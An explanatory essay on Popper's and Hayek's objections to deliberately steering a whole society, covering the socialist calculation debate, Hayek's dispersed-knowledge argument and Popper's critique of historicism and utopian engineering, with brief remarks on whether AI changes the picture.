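# Popper's and Hayek's objections to steering civilization deliberately, and whether AI changes them

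## What steering a civilization means, and what the objections deny

Steering a civilization means deliberately choosing a direction for a whole society, or for humanity, and organising people's efforts to follow it. A state that runs an entire economy by a five-year plan is attempting this, and so is a revolutionary party that tries to build a classless society. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) made the best-known case that nobody can do this well. They held that no person or board can know enough to plan or direct a whole society, and that many separate attempts, each open to criticism and failure, do better than a single design.

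Artificial intelligence could weaken the case against steering, because a system able to do most human cognitive work might gather and process information that no planning board could. It could also make Popper's and Hayek's warnings matter more than they did in the 1940s, because it might let one government or company impose a direction that nobody could later reverse.

Popper grew up in Vienna and was briefly a Marxist in 1919. He later watched Austria's democratic parties fail to stop fascism while Marxists treated it as a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He took a teaching post in New Zealand in 1937, and Germany's annexation of Austria the next year turned him to political philosophy. In New Zealand he wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944–45) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which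 he called his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Hayek, also Viennese, moved to London in 1931 and won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 1974. The lasting theme of his work was spontaneous order, his term for order that nobody designed and that results from people following rules for their own purposes. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) addressed a British public that, he thought, still believed socialism and freedom were compatible, and he reminded it that many fascist leaders, including Mussolini, had started out as socialists. Popper and Hayek became colleagues at the London School of Economics after the war and stayed friends for life.

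### Rules, problems and destinations

Much of the quarrel over planning arises because the word has several meanings. Hayek remarked that in the loose sense everyone except a complete fatalist is a planner, since any political decision ought to involve some foresight. The word covers at least three activities. A government can set general rules, such as a law of contract or a ban on a poison, which apply to everyone and leave people to pursue their own ends. It can take on a particular problem, such as flood damage or unemployment. Or it can choose a goal for the whole society and assign people and resources to reaching it. Only the third activity is steering, and it is the only one that Popper and Hayek rejected outright.

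Hayek wanted the law to do more than his reputation suggests. He complained that defects in corporate and patent law had destroyed competition in many fields, and he thought legislators still had much to do to prevent fraud. He accepted that a state could limit working hours, require sanitary arrangements or restrict dangerous substances, provided that the restriction applied equally to all producers and was not a hidden way to control prices. He wanted people to know the rules in advance so that, within the "known rules of the game", they could make plans without fearing that the government would set out to defeat those plans.

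Hayek also accepted many particular tasks for the state. He saw no threat to freedom in a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, in state help with insurance against sickness and accident, or in relief after earthquakes and floods. He called mass unemployment one of the gravest problems of the time, and preferred to fight it with monetary policy because he worried that very large public works would leave the economy dependent on government spending. Popper went further and wanted the state to protect the economically weak from the economically strong. He also supported a minimum income for all citizens. His method, piecemeal social engineering, was to make limited reforms aimed at specific ills, test them by their results and then revise them.

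Hayek opposed "the deliberate organisation of the labours of society for a definite social goal", a phrase he took from the socialists. He observed that communists and fascists both wanted to organise society this way, though for different goals. Popper called the same ambition utopian social engineering, the remodelling of a whole society according to a definite plan.

Hayek gave a reason to distinguish choosing a destination for a society from solving a very large problem. People with different values can agree that flood victims need help, but a planner who directs all of a society's resources has to weigh every use of them against every other, which requires a ranking of everyone's needs. Hayek called such a ranking a complete ethical code and pointed out that no society has one. Popper supported the same distinction by arguing that everyone can see misery, whereas new forms of happiness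 are theoretical and people find it hard to form an opinion about them.

A whole society also differs from its parts in having nothing outside it. An army steers itself, and Hayek had no objection to organising sections of a free society on military lines for those who liked that life. But he quoted an American engineer with long experience of government planning, who had noticed that any engineering job depends on an area of unplanned activity around it, from which workers come and to which they return if dismissed. Once the plan covers the whole country, dismissed workers have nowhere to go, so managers need another means of discipline, which the engineer thought would be corporal punishment.

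A policy that looks like the answer to one problem can commit a government to steering society toward a destination. Hayek's example was income security. A state can guarantee everyone a minimum income and leave the market alone. But if it promises that nobody will ever lose the income they are used to, pay no longer gives people a reason to change trades when demand shifts. Some of them still have to, so an authority must direct who works where.

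These distinctions make it easier to reconcile two remarks that sound like flat contradictions. Popper wrote, "Instead of posing as prophets we must become the makers of our fate", a line that Cornelissen (2014) uses as a chapter epigraph in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*. Hayek concluded after forty years of work that "we must shed the illusion that we can deliberately 'create the future of mankind'", as quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *Hayek's Life and Work*. Popper meant that people can deal with their problems one after another, while Hayek was denying that they can choose the end state. They still disagree somewhat. Kukathas (1998), in *Hayek, Friedrich August von (1899–1992)*, describes Hayek as growing steadily more critical of government intervention and seeing the threat to civilization in a mistaken confidence that reason can take control of social processes. Popper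 never lost that confidence about small reforms. According to Kerstenetzky (2007), in *Hayek and Popper on ignorance and intervention*, Hayek treated our limited knowledge of society as a reason against intervening, while Popper treated it as a reason to intervene. She finds Popper's position more coherent.

### Prediction, knowledge and power

The case against choosing a destination consists of three claims: nobody can predict a society's future, nobody can gather the knowledge a director would need, and the power a director would need destroys the means of noticing and correcting mistakes. The claims rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

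The objection from prediction is Popper's. He used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course, and he found versions of it in Plato, Hegel and Marx. His shortest argument against it starts from the premise that the growth of knowledge affects what happens in a society. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover later, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery. So nobody can predict the course of a society to the extent that it depends on future discoveries.

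According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. A society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so astronomy's success doesn't show that a society's future can be predicted in the same way. Most science makes conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Forecasters also can't simply extend a trend, because a trend towards greater wealth or freedom lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and a pandemic or a new technology can end it.

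Popper's argument still allows conditional forecasts, such as that a price ceiling will produce shortages, and forecasts that no future discovery would affect. Nor does it show by itself that steering is impossible, since a helmsman can hold a course without knowing the weather for the whole voyage by adjusting as he goes. But it does rule out a planner's claim to know that history is heading for his destination anyway. Popper thought this claim dangerous as well as false, because people who believe it come to regard the suffering along the way as unavoidable. Some philosophers reject even this part of the argument. Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that there can be no laws of social development.

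Hayek's objection from knowledge concerns what a planner can know about the present. He argued that even a planner who cared about every human being would know only a tiny fraction of what they need, because no mind can survey more than a limited field. The planner would also know too little about the means of meeting those needs, since facts about skills, stocks and local conditions are scattered among millions of people, some of whom could not put what they know into words. Economists call this the knowledge problem, and how hard it is depends on whether the information exists before people trade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, much of it does not, because buyers find out what a thing is worth to them by facing a price, and sellers find out what they can charge by losing customers. If so, no computer, however powerful, could collect the information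 beforehand. Better machines for collecting and calculating would shrink the problem if the information already exists and is merely scattered.

Popper and Hayek both contributed to the objection from power. Popper argued that planners who want to remodel a whole society have to concentrate authority in a few hands, and that rulers with that much power do not welcome public criticism, so they stop learning what effects their measures have. Mistakes continue because people inside institutions do not behave as the designers intended, and the planners improvise a response to each surprise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Popper's name for this, "unplanned planning". Popper valued democracy mainly because it lets voters dismiss bad rulers without bloodshed, and he did not claim that majorities are wise.

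Hayek described a similar failure further down the hierarchy. The manager of a state factory neither keeps the profit nor bears the loss, so his superiors judge him by whether he followed the rules. A bad decision that would only lose a private owner money then counts as an offence against the community. The manager is therefore safest taking no risks, and he has good reason to hide anything that goes wrong.

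The objection from power assumes less than the others, only that the planners will get something wrong in their facts or their aims. A perfect forecast or a complete database would answer the other objections but not this one, unless the planners also never made mistakes about what was worth wanting. However, it is a claim about how powerful people behave, so historical evidence can count against it. Several countries in Western Europe built large welfare states after 1945 and remained democracies. That is a problem for anyone who thinks Hayek predicted that every expansion of the state would lead to tyranny. It is much less of a problem for a warning against a single plan for all economic activity, because those countries never adopted one.

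### Undirected processes and error-correcting processes

None of this implies that a result is good because nobody planned it. A process is undirected when nobody chooses its overall outcome. It corrects errors when the people in it can try something, notice that it fails, and change it. A process can have either property without the other.

In an arms race between two rival states, each government builds weapons because the other does, and neither has chosen the total, so the process is undirected. Mistakes in it are also hard to correct. Both governments may see that they are paying more and more for no extra safety, but neither can stop alone without falling behind. In a vaccine trial, by contrast, the designers direct nearly everything. They fix the question in advance, assign volunteers at random to the vaccine or a comparison injection, and hold the staff to a written protocol. But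 they do this to find out whether they were wrong about the vaccine, and an independent board can recommend stopping the trial early if the injections do harm.

Readers of Popper and Hayek usually have the remaining combinations in mind. An ordinary competitive market is undirected and corrects mistakes fairly well, since a seller who misjudges what people want loses money and has to change or close. Stalin's collectivisation of Soviet farming was directed, with hardly any correction. Harvests collapsed, the government silenced its critics, and about 10 million people died, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

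Hayek knew that a market, too, can fail to correct itself. Factory smoke and deforestation largely harm people other than the owner, so the market gives the owner no reason to stop, and Hayek accepted that in such cases the authorities have to regulate directly. He had other reasons for favouring competition, above all that it coordinates people without anyone giving them orders. But when prices left out a harm, he did not defend the outcome on the ground that nobody had designed it. Someone who wants to leave a process alone therefore has to explain, just as a planner does, how the people involved would find out that something had gone wrong and whether they could then do anything about it.

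## Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge, 1920 to 1945

Hayek developed his argument from dispersed knowledge during the socialist calculation debate, a dispute among economists over whether a socialist state could work out what to produce and how. The debate began just after the First World War. The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath drew on the war economy to propose that a socialist state plan "in kind", counting tonnes of coal and hours of work instead of money.

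### Mises on the missing prices

The best-known reply came from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Mises conceded that officials in a socialist state could learn what people want more of. If the state gave people coupons for food, clothing and amusements, and they could swap them with one another, a rate of exchange would emerge, perhaps five cigarettes for a cigar, and officials could learn from it. But because the state would own every mine, machine and factory, nobody would buy or sell them, and they would have no prices.

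Mises asked how the officials would decide whether to build a railway. The line would make it cheaper to move some goods, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. The officials need to know whether the saving exceeds the cost, and nobody can subtract tonnes of iron from hours of labour. In a market economy, everything saved or used up has a price in money. Boettke (2017) writes in *Hayek's Epistemic Liberalism* that without such prices, planners would not know whether to lay rails of steel or of platinum. An engineer may know that both metals would carry a train, but not which one other people need more.

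Many socialists expected labour time to serve as the common unit. Mises objected that labour time leaves out the scarcity of materials. In his example, one good takes eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, another takes nine hours and one unit, and each unit of the material takes an hour to produce. Both goods embody ten hours of labour, so they are equal in accounts kept in hours, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. An hour of skilled work is also not equivalent to an hour of unskilled work. Wages give a rate of exchange between them, but wages come from the market that the socialists wanted to abolish.

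Mises's argument concerned a whole economy under common ownership. He thought that existing state-owned firms could keep sensible accounts because they bought and sold in the surrounding market. He also accepted that a socialist state could manage without prices if nothing ever changed, because it could keep repeating the pattern it had inherited from the market. As Boettke points out, Mises assumed for the sake of argument that the planners meant well, because socialists expected selfishness to fade once private property was abolished.

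### Lange's trial and error

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that an efficient socialist economy would have to satisfy the same equations as a perfectly competitive market. In principle, then, planners could find the prices by solving the equations. Hayek and his London colleague Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. Hayek also republished Mises's essay in a 1935 collection.

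The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that a planning board find prices by trial and error, much as a market does. Abba Lerner, an economist in London, developed the scheme further, and it became known as the Lange–Lerner model. The model depends on a distinction between two senses of "price", which Feiwel (1978) sets out in *Price reform and inflation in Soviet-type economies*. In the everyday sense, a price is the rate at which two goods exchange on a market. In a wider sense, it is "the terms on which alternatives are offered", and Lange held that planners need only this wider kind. A board can announce such terms even if the state owns everything.

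In Lange's system, consumers spend their wages as they please and workers choose their jobs. The board lists a price for every means of production except labour. It instructs the managers of state enterprises to treat these prices as fixed, to produce at the lowest average cost, and to expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board then raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up.

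Suppose the good is tin, and the board first lists it at 40 crowns a kilo. At that price factories order 1,200 tonnes a month, but the mines deliver only 600 because each further kilo would cost more than 40 crowns to extract. The board sees the shortage of 600 tonnes and raises the price to 60. Factories now order 800 tonnes while the mines deliver 1,000, so 200 tonnes pile up. The board then tries 55. Orders and deliveries both come to 900 tonnes, so the board keeps that price.

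These invented figures follow two formulas. At a price of *p* crowns, factories order 2,000 − 20*p* tonnes and mines deliver 20*p* − 200 tonnes, and the two amounts are equal only when *p* is 55. The board has found this price without knowing either formula, so Lange thought he had answered the objection that planners could not solve the equations. He expected the search to be shorter in practice, since a real board would start from the prices it inherited and make small corrections. He credited Mises with forcing socialists to face the problem, and suggested placing a statue of him in the hall of the Central Planning Board.

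*Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) quotes Mises's retort that socialists who keep markets and prices have admitted he was right. He was partly right, because Lange had given up the old hope of doing without prices. But Mises had also insisted that prices for mines and machines could come only from private owners, and in his retort he did not explain why prices set by a board would fail.

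### What the board has to wait for

Hayek (1940) gave a fuller answer in an essay reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He asked how long each list of prices would stay in force, and found that Lange had not decided. Lange wrote in one passage that errors would come to light at the end of an accounting period, but in another that the board would make adjustments constantly.

The interval matters because the facts change while the board is searching for the right price. Suppose a mine floods, and the mines now deliver 400 tonnes less than before at any given price. At the listed price of 55 crowns, factories still order 900 tonnes but receive only 500. Supply and demand would now balance at 65 crowns, with 700 tonnes ordered and delivered. In a market, a seller can raise the price the same afternoon. Under Lange's board, the price cannot change until managers have reported, officials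 have checked the reports and resolved contradictions, and everyone has received the new list.

Meanwhile, buyers have ordered 900 tonnes of tin and only 500 are available, so who gets it depends on something other than price, such as a place in the queue or connections in the ministry. Managers who notice the shortage also know that the price will have to rise. Hayek asked whether they were supposed to ignore this, as Lange's rule implied, or could take advantage of the delay before the price rose. If they stocked up at the old price, they would make the shortage worse.

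A listed price also has to cover a whole class of goods. The board's price for tin would apply to all tin of a standard grade, wherever it was, even though a factory about to halt for lack of solder would pay extra for a tonne in the next town. Hayek argued that the board would need a practically infinite number of prices to capture such differences. The economist Yuri Maltsev wrote in his foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices, and he thought the inevitable result was chaos and shortages.

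A quicker board with a longer list would reduce the problem of late and uniform prices, but it would not answer Hayek's objection about costs. The formula 20*p* − 200 treats the cost of mining as something managers can look up. Hayek replied that the cheapest method "is a thing which has to be discovered", sometimes almost from day to day, and often by someone other than the manager in charge. In a market, an engineer who believes she can extract tin for 45 crowns can open a mine at her own risk and undercut everyone else. Under Lange's rules, she has to convince the board that her method is cheaper before she can try it. Hayek later based his account of competition as a discovery procedure on this point.

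For years the standard histories credited Lange with winning the debate. Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend planning, summarize that account in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993). In it, Mises declared rational planning impossible, Hayek retreated to calling it impractical, and Lange refuted that too. In a later version, which they associate chiefly with the economist Don Lavoie, Mises and Hayek had always been arguing about a constantly changing economy, while Lange had solved a problem about an unchanging one. Cottrell and Cockshott accept neither account. Mises had already made an exception for an unchanging economy in 1920, which is good evidence for Lavoie's version. But Hayek encouraged the misunderstanding, because his remarks about the number of equations suggested that a fast enough calculator would settle the matter.

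### Tin, and the summary in a price

In 1937 Hayek asked how people come to know what they need to know for their plans to fit together. Boettke notes that Hayek regarded this as ultimately an empirical question. Hayek gave his best-known answer in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that no single mind ever has all the facts about what people want and what means are available, though he conceded that if one did, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. Since everybody makes plans, Hayek thought the real dispute was whether a single authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately.

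Hayek illustrated the second arrangement with tin. Tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for it, and most users will never know which. In the numbers above, the price rises from 55 to 65 crowns. A cannery that values a kilo of tin at 58 crowns switches to glass jars, while a solder maker that values it at 90 keeps buying. The cannery's orders make glass a little scarcer, so other users of glass economise, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for glass. All this happens without anyone giving an order, and perhaps only a handful of people know about the flooded mine.

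The price summarizes what buyers and sellers know because they have all acted on their own knowledge. The mine's owner knows he has less to sell, other mine owners know their costs, and each factory manager knows how badly the factory needs the metal. Without learning these details, the cannery's manager can see from the price that other people have uses for tin worth at least 65 crowns a kilo, which is all he needs to know. Hayek compared a producer who watches prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

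Lange could answer that his board would also raise the price of tin to 65, and that the cannery would then behave as it does in a market. But in a market, a trader who hears of the flood buys tin, which helps push up the price before anyone has written a report. Lange's procedure starts only after officials have recorded a shortage, so it depends on somebody noticing the change, describing it in the board's categories and passing it on.

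But Hayek made the summary sound more complete than it is. He wrote that a user has no interest in the causes of a scarcity beyond their effects on his own business. That is reasonable for this week's purchases. If the cannery is considering rebuilding its production line for glass, however, it would like to know whether the mine will reopen next month or never, and it cannot learn that from today's price alone.

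### Scattered, changing, tacit, and too much for one mind

Hayek's claim about knowledge contains several claims, and a planner would need a different remedy for each.

Much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals. Hayek's examples include a shipper who finds cargo for half-empty steamers, an estate agent who deals in temporary opportunities, and a trader who profits from price differences between places. He accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought it would lack knowledge of this kind. Still, a shipper can report an empty hold, and a planner with a good enough network could collect many such reports.

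The facts also change quickly. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change, and that economists overlooked this because they worked with totals, which look much steadier than the events behind them. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. Faster reporting would help a planner only if somebody could also decide and act on the reports in time.

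Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holder cannot fully put it into words. Hayek did not use the term in 1945, but he wrote about how much people learn on the job after their training, and about details that disappear when statisticians lump unlike things together. The philosopher Emanuele Martinelli helps to separate these difficulties in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* by distinguishing situated knowledge, which depends on who holds it and in what context, from tacit knowledge. He imagines a woman named Sarah who needs a car and whose uncle, the local mechanic, would give her a discount. Sarah could easily write that down, but a planner would have to think of asking. She may be unable to write down her feel for her own abilities, but in a market she can act on it without explaining it to anyone.

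Finally, no single mind could process all these facts even if it received them. Mises relied on this argument in 1920, when he wrote that one man's mind was too weak to master the countless possibilities of production. Hayek gave it less weight in 1945, having conceded that a mind with all the facts would face only a problem of logic. Lange's later claim that a computer could solve the equations in under a second addresses the objection about processing but not the others.

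### How far the argument reaches

Even if all these claims are true, the conclusion is only comparative. Hayek asked which system makes fuller use of the knowledge people have. He wrote that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features of the existing system, especially people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own skill. At most, then, he showed that a planner allocates resources worse than prices do, without showing how much worse. A government fighting a war may accept the loss. Martinelli believes that full central planning is impossible whatever the technology, but he notes that the argument does not rule out steering parts of an economy, for instance by regulating some prices or stimulating demand.

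Mises wanted to say that markets get more "useful effect" out of the same resources, but Cottrell and Cockshott ask to whom the effect is useful, and by whose definition. To rank two systems by how well they satisfy wants, someone has to decide how much each person's wants count, and Mises never decided this.

The planners' best reply is that prices leave things out, and Mises himself gave an example. An investor planning a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall can count the lost tourist revenue, but the waterfall's beauty does not appear in his accounts. Mises did not think this was a problem, because people value beauty directly and can weigh it against money. That is true when the same person would gain the money and lose the view. If the villagers lose the view instead, the investor has no more reason to spare the waterfall than a factory owner has to limit smoke that harms other people.

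A planning board could include such a loss in the price. Suppose that, before the flood, smoke from smelting did 10 crowns' worth of damage for every kilo of tin. If the board charges producers for the damage, the balancing price rises from 55 to 60 crowns and output falls from 900 to 800 tonnes. But a government in a market economy can levy the same 10 crowns as a tax and let buyers and sellers adjust. Either way, someone has to estimate the damage, and the people who breathe the smoke have much of the relevant knowledge. The reply refutes the view that market prices already reflect everything that matters, but it gives little support to replacing them with a board's prices.

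Lange claimed two other advantages for his system, according to the economist Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Incomes would be more equal, because nobody would live off capital, and planners would invest with a longer view than markets do. Equality matters here because prices reflect what people can pay as well as what they need. A rich buyer acting on a whim can outbid a poor buyer in need, and the cannery sees the same 65 crowns whichever of them drives the price. Governments can deal with some of this by redistributing income and leaving prices alone. The point about investment is harder for Hayek to answer, because people who are not yet born cannot bid for tin. An owner may hold some back to sell later, but only for as long as she expects to gain by waiting.

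### Ends without a price

Both sides of the debate mostly took society's goals as settled before calculation began. Mises wrote that a socialist state needs no calculation to decide whether it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, since that depends on what people want. Calculation begins once the choice is made and the state must find the most economical way to carry it out. Lange's method also requires what Feiwel calls a preference function, a ranking to guide choices, which can be the planners' or the consumers'. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel say the old question of whether central planning can be efficient has been settled in the planners' favour. But they point out that the question was about a board assumed to have perfect knowledge of resources and techniques, perfect obedience, and a "social welfare function", a formula that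 ranks possible outcomes for the whole society.

People who want to steer a civilization have to supply that ranking. They might want to settle other planets, keep half the land wild, or limit the population. Such goals have no market price. A government could adopt one of them and buy everything it needed at market prices, and Hayek's tin example would not be an objection. It would become an objection to the goal itself only if the project grew so large that the government was the main buyer of nearly everything, because prices would then mostly reflect its own orders.

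To use the argument against steering, a follower of Hayek has to add that knowledge of what is worth pursuing is, like knowledge about tin, scattered, changing and partly tacit, so that people find out what they value by living with the results. Hayek came close to saying this when he wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". The idea is plausible for a choice of career or home, but less convincing for a goal such as a stable climate, which people can only reach or miss together and may simply disagree about.

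A case against steering also needs to identify some way for people to judge goals, as profit and loss let them judge methods. Hayek claimed in 1945 that the problem he had described arises with nearly all social phenomena, including language and most of our cultural inheritance. But words and customs have no prices, and his few sentences on them do not explain how people discover that a custom has become harmful. Boettke observes that people also learn through politics, from votes, budgets and campaign contributions rather than prices, and that they learn different things from it. The case against steering has to show that people can recognise and abandon a bad goal by such means, and that they would lose this ability if somebody chose a single goal for everyone.

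## Popper's argument against redesigning society as a whole, 1944 to 1957

In the 1930s, Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false, and that scientists learn by finding out where their guesses were wrong. In *The Poverty of Historicism* and the ninth chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he applied the same standard to politics and asked how a government that remodels a whole society would ever find out that it had made a mistake.

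Popper also attacked the belief that history has a course that such a government could know in advance. This argument reached its final form in the preface to the 1957 book edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. He admitted there that his 1940s papers had shown historicism to be "a poor method" without refuting it. He now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons" (quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*).

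### Why nobody can predict the course of history

Popper bases his short refutation on the growth of knowledge. His premises are that new knowledge strongly affects history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within seven years the United States had destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. In 1935, someone forecasting the next two decades of war and diplomacy could have studied every treaty and factory in Europe and still missed this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts social theories and ethical or religious ideas as knowledge in this argument, so a new argument against slavery is as much a part of the growth of knowledge as a new weapon.

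Popper applied the second premise to machines as well as people. Neither a scientist nor a calculating machine can work out its own future results in advance, because working them out would mean already having them. The same limit applies to a group of forecasters working together, because a forecast of the group's own discoveries would have to contain those discoveries.

But a forecaster can often know that a discovery is coming without knowing what it is. A drug company hires chemists because it expects them to find something it can sell. An economist can predict that batteries will be cheaper in ten years without knowing which chemistry they will use. The second premise is no obstacle to predicting a social change that depends only on cheap batteries, but it is a serious one if the change depends on whether the batteries use lithium, which comes from a few countries, or salt, which is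 available anywhere. How much Popper's argument rules out therefore depends on how much the details of discoveries matter, which we cannot determine by logic alone.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the argument with Popper's belief that past conditions and natural laws do not completely fix the future. The argument does not depend on that belief, because even in a fully determined universe, people would have to finish their calculations before knowing the results.

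Popper had a separate objection to laws of historical development. A physicist can test a proposed law on new cases, but there is only one human history, and a description of a single process is not a law. He compared the historicist to someone who has watched only one caterpillar grow and so cannot predict that it will become a butterfly. Popper accepted that historians can compare events that have happened many times, such as revolutions and inflations, and he wanted social scientists to look for regularities in them. He rejected only a law for the whole course of history.

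Popper still accepted a good deal of forecasting. He distinguished a prophecy, such as a warning that a typhoon is coming, from a technological prediction, such as that a shelter will withstand a typhoon only if it is reinforced in a certain way. He thought social science should supply technological predictions, and that they are most useful as warnings about what is impossible. One of his examples was that a government cannot impose tariffs on farm products and lower the cost of living at the same time. Another, in which he took Hayek's side in the calculation debate, was that a centrally planned society cannot have prices that serve the same function as competitive prices.

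Popper's argument also allows short-range forecasts. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he reported his opponents' reply that a strategist may properly try to foresee the outcome of a battle, and that no sharp line separates such a forecast from a prophecy about centuries. This reply does little to help them, because forecasting gets harder as the period lengthens and more discoveries fall within it. A battle lasts a few days, and the armies are unlikely to discover anything important before it ends.

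Popper also thought that prophecies do harm whether or not they are accurate. People who announce that democracy is doomed discourage those who would defend it, and so help bring about what they predict. Others conclude that they need not resist the outcome because it is certain.

### What planners cannot learn

A government can pursue a goal without claiming that history is heading towards it, so Popper needed other arguments against utopian engineering. The most ambitious was that controlling a whole society is logically impossible, because every new control creates new relations between people, which must then be controlled too, without end. If a ministry appoints inspectors to watch factory managers, for example, someone must then watch how the inspectors and managers deal with each other. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) remarked in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, a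 Marxist review of Popper's book, that this sort of refutation took little ingenuity. He had a point, because the argument works only against someone who wants to control every relation in a society, and most planners would be content to control the important ones.

Popper's practical arguments apply to those planners too. Suppose a government is considering ten reforms, each of which it can adopt or leave out. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, including the one with no reforms. If the government introduces all ten at once, it can compare only one new combination with the society it had before. If output per head then rises by 3 per cent, the government cannot tell how much each reform contributed or which ones to keep. Perhaps nine did good and the tenth cancelled most of the gain, or perhaps one did good and the other nine were useless.

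Introducing ten reforms one at a time, measuring each result and keeping only those that help takes ten trials. If no reform alters the effect of another, the reforms kept are also the best of all 1,024 combinations, so there is no need to test every combination. But ten reforms form 45 pairs, and in any pair one reform may change what the other does.

Statisticians can separate the effects of ten changes made in the same year if different districts receive different mixtures of them, but a utopian engineer applies one design to the only society he has and keeps no district apart for comparison. Popper wrote that the sociological knowledge needed for large-scale engineering was "simply non-existent" because we lacked practical experience. J. McKenzie Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, a chapter of his book *The Open Society as an Enemy*, points out that this reason does not support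 Popper's claim that we *cannot* have the knowledge, since a lack of practice shows only that we do not have it yet. Alexander still sides with Popper on this point, because the Soviet Union did practise, with enormous effort, and failed.

Planners also have to deal with effects they did not foresee. Alexander recounts that in 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked why sofas kept getting bigger and why chandeliers had become so heavy that they might pull out of the ceiling. The planning offices had measured success by how much raw material a factory used, so workers made everything larger. Khrushchev's remedy was to attach prices to the goods, but the planners were to set those prices too. Popper called this kind of patching "unplanned planning". Nobody designed the remedy to fit the rest of the plan, and it has further effects that nobody foresaw.

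Philosophy Now's *The Open Society Revisited* concludes that anyone who attempts holistic engineering will end up doing piecemeal work. Popper still considered the attempt dangerous, because such planners improvise on a scale that no cautious reformer would dare and have not prepared for surprises.

Popper also argued that rebuilding a society hurts many people for a long time, and they complain. Planners who stopped for every complaint would never finish, so they have to ignore most complaints and, before long, suppress them. Popper conceded that many complaints would be unreasonable, but officials who suppress those also suppress the reasonable ones, so they don't learn when the plan is failing. He added, following Hayek, that power is easier to centralize than knowledge.

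The length of such a project makes this worse. Alexander mentions the Elizabeth line, a 42-kilometre railway in London that goes back to ideas from 1919 and opened in 2022. Rebuilding a society would take generations, and each new leader would have to want the same society as their predecessor. If each successor has a 70 per cent chance of keeping to the plan (an invented figure), the chance that four in a row do so is about 24 per cent. A leader who prefers another design would start pulling down what the last one built, and people would have suffered for a society that nobody completes.

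Alexander thinks Popper's case rests mainly on missing knowledge, because every society has to deal with the other problems, balancing competing interests and handing over power. He underrates Popper's argument about complaints. A democratic government also leaves some people worse off, but they can protest in the newspapers and vote against it. Popper was describing a government that has to prevent such opposition, and it would be in trouble even if it had started with excellent information.

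When people do not behave as the design requires, a planner can revise the design or use schooling and propaganda to produce people who suit it. Popper thought that a committed utopian would try to change the people. Popper's example was Sparta, which partly inspired Plato's ideal state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sparta took boys from their families at a young age and trained them mainly as soldiers, producing men who were loyal to the city and submissive to authority. Once a state remakes its people in this way, nobody can test whether the new society is a success, because its rulers can treat an unhappy citizen as not yet fit to live in it. Popper had made the same complaint about theories that no observation could contradict.

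Schools in open societies shape children too, so Popper cannot have objected to all shaping. The difference is whether the people a policy has shaped can still reject it, as former pupils of a state school can by voting to close it.

Plato had proposed a more drastic fresh start. The new rulers would send everyone over the age of ten out of the city and bring up the remaining children themselves. Popper replied that the rulers also grew up in the old society and carry its mistakes with them. They cannot stand outside society while they rebuild it, and people still need food in the meantime.

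### Piecemeal engineering and the fight against suffering

Popper's alternative was to reform single institutions. His examples, which Alexander quotes, include health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgets to counter a depression, and educational reform. He regarded each as an experiment, and noted that people already experiment whenever they introduce a new tax or kind of insurance. If unemployment insurance works badly, the government can change the contributions or benefits while schools and courts carry on as before. Because the rest of society stays roughly the same, people have some chance of seeing what the change did. Hayek also favoured gradual reform but disliked calling it "engineering".

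Popper's scientific model is less helpful for choosing the goals of social engineering. He drew a strict line between facts and decisions, holding that no quantity of facts can settle what people ought to pursue. Cornelissen argues that this makes the distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering hard to maintain. If reason can judge only means, the piecemeal reformer and the utopian have both simply decided on their goals. Popper would need a wider idea of reason that covers the choice of ends, and Cornelissen thinks Popper's theory of knowledge has no room for it.

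Popper wanted reformers to choose aims that people could agree on without first agreeing about the good life. They should attack what Marcuse quotes him as calling "definite wrongs", such as exploitation, poverty and unemployment. He thought governments should fight avoidable misery and leave increasing happiness mostly to private initiative. He worried that a mandate to produce the greatest happiness would give a ruler an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship, since the ruler could claim to know better than his subjects what would make them happy.

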